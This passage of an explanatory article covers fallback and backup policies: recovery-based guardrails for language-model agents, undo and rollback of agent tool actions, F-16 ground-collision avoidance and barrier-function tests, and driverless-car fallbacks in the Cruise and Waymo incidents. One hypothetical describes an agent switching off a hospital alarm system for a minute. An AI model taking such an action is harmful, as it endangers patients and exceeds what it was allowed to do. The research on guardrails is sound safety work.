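In another benchmark, a controller for a car had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verification found a possible violation after three steps. The simulations may have missed a rare failure, or the boxes may have included states that the car can't reach. Changing the action in 39 cells was enough to complete the proof.

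If the procedure returns a repaired controller, the proof is sound for the model. The procedure may instead return no answer, either because no repair exists or because the boxes are too large to prove one. The tests covered only machines with few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues think the most important remaining problem is scaling up.

### When refusal is the backup policy

A large language model can also act as a controller, taking a description of the situation and outputting an action, such as a click, a purchase or a steering command. Developers often add a guardrail, a second program that blocks dangerous outputs. Blocking an output amounts to a backup policy of doing nothing. This works well when someone asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions, but if a car is approaching a wall, doing nothing lets it keep coasting toward the wall.

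In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) treat a guardrail as a safety filter with a learned recovery policy. They define failure by outcomes in the world rather than by the text the model writes. For a shopping agent, the safety margin could be the user's bank balance minus their monthly living costs.

The agent doesn't see the true state of the world, s. It has only a summary z of its recent observations and actions. The safety value is

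V(z) = max over policies of min over time of ℓ(s),

where ℓ is the margin, and z is recoverable if V(z) ≥ 0. The guardrail also estimates Q(z, a), the value of writing the action a and then recovering as well as possible. If Q(z, a) is positive, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the guardrail substitutes the action with the highest Q.

When outcomes are random, the method averages over future values. If an action leads to a value of 1 with 90 per cent probability and −1 with 10 per cent, the average is 0.8, so the action passes even though it fails one time in ten.

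Pandya and colleagues trained the guardrail by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. A language model scores every token, or fragment of text, that could come next. The training turns these scores into estimates of Q, using a discounted equation like the one above. The margin changes only when the agent finishes writing an action and the world responds. The guardrail chooses only among tokens that were likely under the original model, to avoid gibberish. Training for the driving task took 66 hours on one graphics card.

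### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the first test, a simulated car moved at constant speed, so it couldn't stop and had to steer around two obstacles. The model received a text description of the car's position, heading and surroundings, then chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows what happened when each recovery policy controlled the car for the whole run.

| Recovery policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
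|---|---|---|
| Trained with full access to the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Text-based guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The guardrail's estimates were often too optimistic. It approved 99 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy could keep the car safe, but it also approved 44 per cent of those after which that policy failed. Pandya and colleagues found that the learned values were close to those of the policy with full access, so the weakness lies partly in the recovery policy, which performed worse than its values implied.

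They then used the guardrail to protect three other language models, and it gave the highest success rate with each. For comparison, they trained a version of Llama Guard, an existing guardrail, to predict whether the next action would cause a collision. This version had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm. The car reached the goal no more often with it than without it.

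Pandya and colleagues also combined these alarms with a recovery policy that reached the goal 81.9 per cent of the time when it was in control from start to finish. The success rate still hardly improved. The alarms came one step before a collision, which was often too late to steer around the obstacle.

The second test was a shopping site where the agent had to get a cart under a budget of 50 dollars and could remove at most five items before checkout. Removals are limited, like braking distance. Suppose a cart costs 120 dollars, its two most expensive items cost 40 and 35, and the agent has two removals left. Removing those two items brings the total to 45 dollars. If the agent removes a 5-dollar item first, the lowest total it can then reach is 75 dollars, so it can no longer meet the budget, although checkout is still one step away. The guardrail and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of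 eight starting carts, compared with five for the model the guardrail was built from. Eight carts are too few to distinguish these results reliably.

In the third test, the guardrail advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, and learned to adapt its wording to that driver. For example, when the driver responded only to urgent warnings, the guardrail stressed the danger and put the instruction in capitals. Intervening only when needed, it raised the success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent with an ordinary driver and from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent with the driver that responded only to urgent warnings. However, the guardrail's prompt included the correct steering action, so the test measured how well it could persuade a driver, not whether it could work out the correct action itself.

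The models in these tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The method also needs a simulator that reports real outcomes during training, and many software tasks lack such a simulator.

### Predictions by newer models

Other guardrails use a language model to predict what an action will lead to. *SafeMCP* (2026) trains a model to classify the predicted next state as safe, critical or unsafe. In critical states, it withholds the tools that could cause irreversible harm but lets the agent use the others.

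In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested predictive guardrails with four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents carried out both digital workflows and simulated household tasks. In one version, an agent could read a prediction and decide what to do with it. In the other, a predicted violation blocked the action and the agent had to propose a new one.

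Blocking raised the safety score in digital workflows for all four models, by 2.7 to 10 points out of 100, but three of them completed less of their work. In household tasks, the share demonstrably completed safely rose from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini and fell for the other three models. With blocking, the models also processed about six times as much text in the workflows and three times as much in the household tasks. Optional predictions lowered the workflow safety score for two of the models.

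The predictions got worse further into the future, and detecting lost states early depends on those longer-range predictions. Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the safety gains remained when they deliberately corrupted the predictions. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, whether or not the prediction is accurate. These guardrails have no recovery policy, so a blocked agent still has to find a safe alternative by itself.

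### Undoing software actions

Unlike a car, a software agent can sometimes undo its last action, for example by restoring a deleted file. Undoing can then serve as a backup policy. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if a later action can return the world to its previous state. It distinguishes the state of the world from the agent's own memory and beliefs, because restoring one doesn't restore the other. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together but keeps a record of the failed attempts so that the agent can learn from them.

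*POLAR* (2026) applies the idea of a backup policy most directly. It works out a sequence of recovery actions before the agent acts, so a reviewer can inspect them before approving the action. Other systems prepare a compensating action for each step of a workflow, or keep a list of completed actions and reverse them in turn if something goes wrong.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. Deleting a public message, for example, doesn't make its readers forget it.

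They classified 536 tools that agents can use on a five-level scale, from R0 for tools that change nothing to R4 for tools with effects the agent can't take back, such as disclosure. They put 333 tools at R0 and 115 of the other 203 at R4, so an agent can't simply undo the effects of more than half of the tools that change anything. These labels are drafts. When one author reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, only 75 kept their original level, and most of the others moved to a higher one.

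Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo procedures on files, databases and Git, a system that records versions of software. Restoring an old copy of a file brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the versions instead preserved those edits if they were in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had since added to it. In Git, the documented way to undo a commit didn't restore an unfinished merge.

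Effects are harder to undo once they leave the agent's own computer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the new rollback systems still depend on outside companies to reverse effects such as payments. Restoring an earlier checkpoint can even cause harm if it erases the agent's record of a payment and the agent pays again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

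A reversible action can still do damage before it is reversed. For example, an agent that switches off a hospital's alarm system for a minute could endanger patients even if it then restores every setting. An irreversible action, such as sending a routine email, may be harmless. A guardrail therefore has to estimate the possible harm as well as check whether the action can be reversed.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

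A filter that simulates a learned backup policy before relying on it still needs a forward invariant terminal set and a bound on the model's errors. A filter that relies directly on a learned value function needs a proven bound on that function's error, and the states it accepts must form a controlled invariant set. For controllers with few state variables, the designer can instead verify the controller and machine together, as Kresse and colleagues do.

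Testing can support a weaker, statistical claim. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, an engineer needs about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. The result applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. The text-based driving guardrail failed in almost one run in five, far too often to support such a claim.

Language-model agents pose a further problem because the same text can describe several states of the world. Pandya and colleagues note that a rigorous version of their method would have to keep all of those states out of the failure set, whereas their current version uses a single estimate.

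*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) aims for a safety guarantee without a known model. It uses logs of an agent's past actions to build a filter that limits the probability of an unsafe outcome during a task of bounded length. The certificate covers any agent that obeys the filter, so developers can replace the language model without recertifying the filter. They would still need new logs if the software around the agent changed, because the old logs would no longer show what the agent's actions do.

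## How have fallback manoeuvres performed on real aircraft and vehicles?

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic fallback, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, describes how it works in *Auto GCAS*. The safe set is the airspace above the terrain, as given by a digital map. The backup policy is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g, or five times the acceleration of gravity. The manoeuvre starts when the system predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, at the last moment at which it can still prevent the collision.

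According to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, the system should activate only when a ground collision would otherwise follow. Activating any earlier would make it useless to fighter pilots, who often dive and fly low on purpose. FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction* puts a different requirement first, "Do No Harm", which means that the system must not make flying less safe.

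### The last moment to pull up

A simplified flight model gives an idea of the height that the manoeuvre needs. It comes from Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, who used it for a different F-16 system. With the wings level, the pitch angle θ changes at the rate

θ' = (g/V)(n − cos θ),

where V is the speed and n is the load factor, the number of g that the pilot feels. Height changes at the rate V sin θ. Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating from a dive angle γ up to level flight gives the height lost in the pull-up:

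(V²/g) ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)).

An aircraft diving at 60 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 480 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up, plus another 173 metres for each second before the pull begins. If it needs one second to roll level first, the lowest height from which it can recover is about 650 metres, or 2,140 feet.

That agrees fairly well with figures from the 2018 crash of an F-16 from the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, during practice. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the pilot lost consciousness after a manoeuvre that peaked at more than 8 g. When he stopped moving the controls, the aircraft was roughly 3,500 feet above the ground and descending at over 600 feet per second. At its dive angle, recovery was impossible below 2,300 feet, and it passed that height about two seconds later. About three seconds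 after that, the pilot regained consciousness and pulled back on the stick at 406 feet, with about a second left before impact. An observer radioed him to recover just as the aircraft hit the ground.

Any automatic recovery would have had to begin within those first two seconds. A warning would not have helped, since the pilot couldn't respond. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) cites research that puts the total period of incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds.

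### Pilots saved, and the system's limits

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto GCAS saved two pilots within four months of its introduction. In the first case, it pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Lockheed Martin describes another case, in which a student in Arizona blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft level and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness and pulled harder.

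Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the difference may be one later save.

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths, but the 98 per cent is a claim about capability rather than a record of performance in service.

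The version in service lets the pilot override the manoeuvre, which matters if the system is wrong but also limits the protection it gives. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes the NASA engineer Mark Skoog on earlier flight tests in which a 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more height. In the dive above, the aircraft would lose about 170 feet from a 0.3-second delay alone, and pushing the stick the wrong way would also steepen the dive.

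Another limit is that many aircraft don't have Auto GCAS. A Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026. According to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), Taiwan then wrote to a US Air Force general to ask for faster installation of the system. The United States released new flight-control software in July, which was still being tested in October.

Not every aircraft can use the same manoeuvre. By the formula above, a heavy transport limited to 2 g would need about 1,650 metres to recover from the same dive. Near a mountain, turning may be better than climbing. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (2016) therefore tested systems that choose among three or five escape paths.

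A version of the system for small aeroplanes prevented a ground collision in 98.5 per cent of more than 60,000 simulated situations, according to *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025). But when it was tested on recorded tracks from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have taken control unnecessarily on over 30 per cent of them, especially near airports. A normal landing looks like a ground collision unless the system recognises the runway, and practice landings caused some of the false alarms. Hook and colleagues consider the protection very strong but say that this version needs further tuning. A pilot who is repeatedly interrupted on approach might well switch the system off.

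### A barrier function on an F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler kind of filter on the VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force has modified for experiments. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Like van Wijk and colleagues' simplified backup CBF, their filter, called Guardrails, mixes the nominal action, here the pilot's command, with the backup action. The backup action's share is

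λ = e^(−β·max(0, m)).

Here m is the smallest safety margin in the computer's simulation of the backup policy, including the margin for reaching the terminal set, and β sets how close to the limit the filter starts to act. When m is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has control. When m reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup policy takes over completely. Unlike van Wijk and colleagues' version, Guardrails doesn't need a sensitivity matrix.

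The backup policy is a level turn through 180 degrees, in whichever direction is shorter. It ends in a terminal set of states where the aircraft has completed the turn and is flying away from the boundary. A level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ and has a radius of V²/(g tan φ). At 200 metres per second, for example, a 60-degree bank requires 2 g and gives a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, so the filter has to intervene well before the aircraft reaches the boundary.

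In the September 2024 tests, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The table describes the main kinds of test. A geofence is a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Load exceeded the limits by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed towards the ceiling, then the floor | Aircraft stayed within the limits but bounced gently |
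| Geofence | Flew at the fence, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Aircraft turned parallel to the fence and didn't cross it |
| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once in a shallow descent | Aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up, and the pilot then took over |
| Geofence, floor and load | Attacked the limits repeatedly, for ten minutes in one test | Fence and floor held, with slight excesses in load |

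Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 planned tests, which took five flights. They treat the excess loads as minor violations, which happened because the filter clamped the commanded load, not the actual load. In the model, the load follows the command without overshooting, but the real aircraft's response is more complicated. Adding a margin to the limit or using a more detailed model would fix this.

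The blend caused the bouncing because λ rose as the pilot pushed towards the floor, and the backup policy pushed back. Then λ fell and the pilot pushed down again. A steeper blend or a stronger backup would reduce the oscillation, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits. The filter also began to act further from the floor than necessary.

A more serious gap is that the model ignores changes in airspeed, as well as wind. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of the tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air. Without some such limit, a backup turn could keep the aircraft inside the fence and above the floor but leave it too slow to keep flying.

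The tests also used an imaginary floor, at 18,700 feet. This made them safe to run, because dropping slightly below the floor would have harmed nobody, but it also meant they involved none of the terrain-map errors that Auto GCAS has to handle.

### Drones and a simulated Segway

The same blending method had already worked on small drones. The safe set was a box in the air, and the backup policy braked the drone to a standstill some distance inside the walls. The terminal set consisted of states inside the box with very low speed. Singletary and colleagues report that, in outdoor tests, a drone stopped from more than 100 kilometres per hour without crossing the boundary. Even at a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, stopping from that speed would take about 39 metres.

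In *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, a California Institute of Technology thesis, Singletary (2022) tested backup filters on racing drones flying alone and in groups. The filters were meant to prevent collisions and keep the drones inside a boundary. One version can run on a microcontroller with very little computing power.

The thesis also applied backup filters to a robot arm and a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance, but only in simulation. A physical test on the Segway would have been useful, because it can't respond to danger by locking its wheels without tipping over.

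### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car needs a fallback manoeuvre for when a sensor fails, the weather exceeds its limits or it can't work out how to continue. Engineers and regulators call the intended result a minimal risk condition. SAE International's standard vocabulary for automated driving defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The manoeuvre is a backup policy, and the minimal risk condition is its terminal set.

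The definition is broad enough that the car may either stop in its lane or pull over. Stopping in the lane is simpler and needs no gap in the traffic, but the car then becomes an obstacle. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to keep moving, possibly with a faulty sensor.

Rules may also limit how hard the car brakes. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, generally sets a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared during this manoeuvre. At that rate, a car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour needs about 163 metres to stop, but gentler braking gives following drivers more time to react.

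A minimal risk condition only has to reduce risk. Unlike the terminal sets in the proofs, it doesn't require proof that the car can stay there safely forever, and a car in a live traffic lane usually can't.

### A pullover in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked too late to avoid her, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

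Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. According to their reports, published in January 2024, the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and didn't recognise that a person was underneath it. For a minor side impact, pulling out of traffic could have been a reasonable response.

The two impacts need separate judgements. Once the woman had landed just in front of the car, the car may have been unable to stop in time, which would make that state unrecoverable. Whether a more cautious driver would have slowed down earlier, on seeing a pedestrian in the next lane, is a separate question.

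After the first stop, however, the car could still have avoided causing further injury by its motion. Staying still was an admissible action and would have prevented the dragging. Instead, the car misjudged its state, which triggered a fallback that was harmful from its actual state. Being parked at the kerb is normally a good end state, but the safe set has to cover the whole route to it. The filter could not predict the violation because its model of the surroundings did not include the woman.

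In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. According to its recall notice, a fault could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay where it was. The repair changed when this fallback applied but kept it for other situations.

### Stopped at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and some blocked other vehicles. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

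Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late. Waymo also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, and promised to give them more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

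By this account, the stopped cars had located themselves correctly and, in most cases, interpreted the lights correctly. Their safe set required them to avoid a collision, and uncertainty about a junction triggered the fallback, which was to wait. Waiting kept each car from hitting anything, but the end state was unsuitable because a car in the middle of a junction can block a fire engine. A safe set that includes access for emergency vehicles would exclude that state.

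The fallback also depended on remote workers shared by all the cars, so testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal the delays that occur when many cars ask for help at once. Suppose 20 workers can each answer one request a minute. If the cars send 15 requests a minute, each car gets an answer almost immediately. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes.

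California's Assembly Bill 1777, whose main provisions start in July 2026, lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area and gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly. The police can also issue the company a notice of noncompliance when a car without a driver breaks a traffic law. An order to clear an area does little for a car that has already stopped and can't determine how to move, so the company still needs a fallback that gets the car out of the way.

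A collision in January 2026 was closer to the lost states described in earlier sections. A Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road near a school from behind a parked vehicle, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact, which would have removed more than 87 per cent of its kinetic energy. If that is right, the fallback worked as well as it could once the child appeared. The federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street outside a school, which concerns its speed before the child appeared.

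### Estimating how often fallbacks fail

Fourteen successes in 14 independent, randomly chosen tests would rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The VISTA tests weren't random. Engineers chose the limits and manoeuvres in advance, and one aircraft flew them all within two weeks. The tests are good evidence that the method can work on a real jet, and they uncovered faults that hadn't shown up in the model, but they provide little evidence about rare failures.

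The Auto GCAS figures have a different weakness, as they include only successes. Twelve saves would be an excellent record if the system had never failed, but if six aircraft had also crashed with it running, it would have failed a third of the time. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how often aircraft needed the system, including when it acted too late or not at all. It also requires judging each save, since some pilots might have recovered by themselves.

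Reports of driverless-car incidents, by contrast, tend to overrepresent failures, because a car that drags a pedestrian is investigated while one that pulls over uneventfully attracts no attention. Waymo's 7,000 junction crossings could be the denominator of a failure rate, but there is no matching count of the cars that stalled. The crossings were also not independent, because one power cut affected them all.

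Even official incident data can be incomplete. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its early crash reports to the federal regulator had left out that its vehicle dragged a pedestrian. A usable estimate of how well fallback manoeuvres perform would require a record of every activation and every missed activation, including the conditions at the time and what happened after the vehicle reached its end state.

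A single incident can still establish that a fault exists. The Cruise collision justified changing the software in all 950 cars because any of them could have failed in the same way, although one collision couldn't show how often pullovers go wrong.
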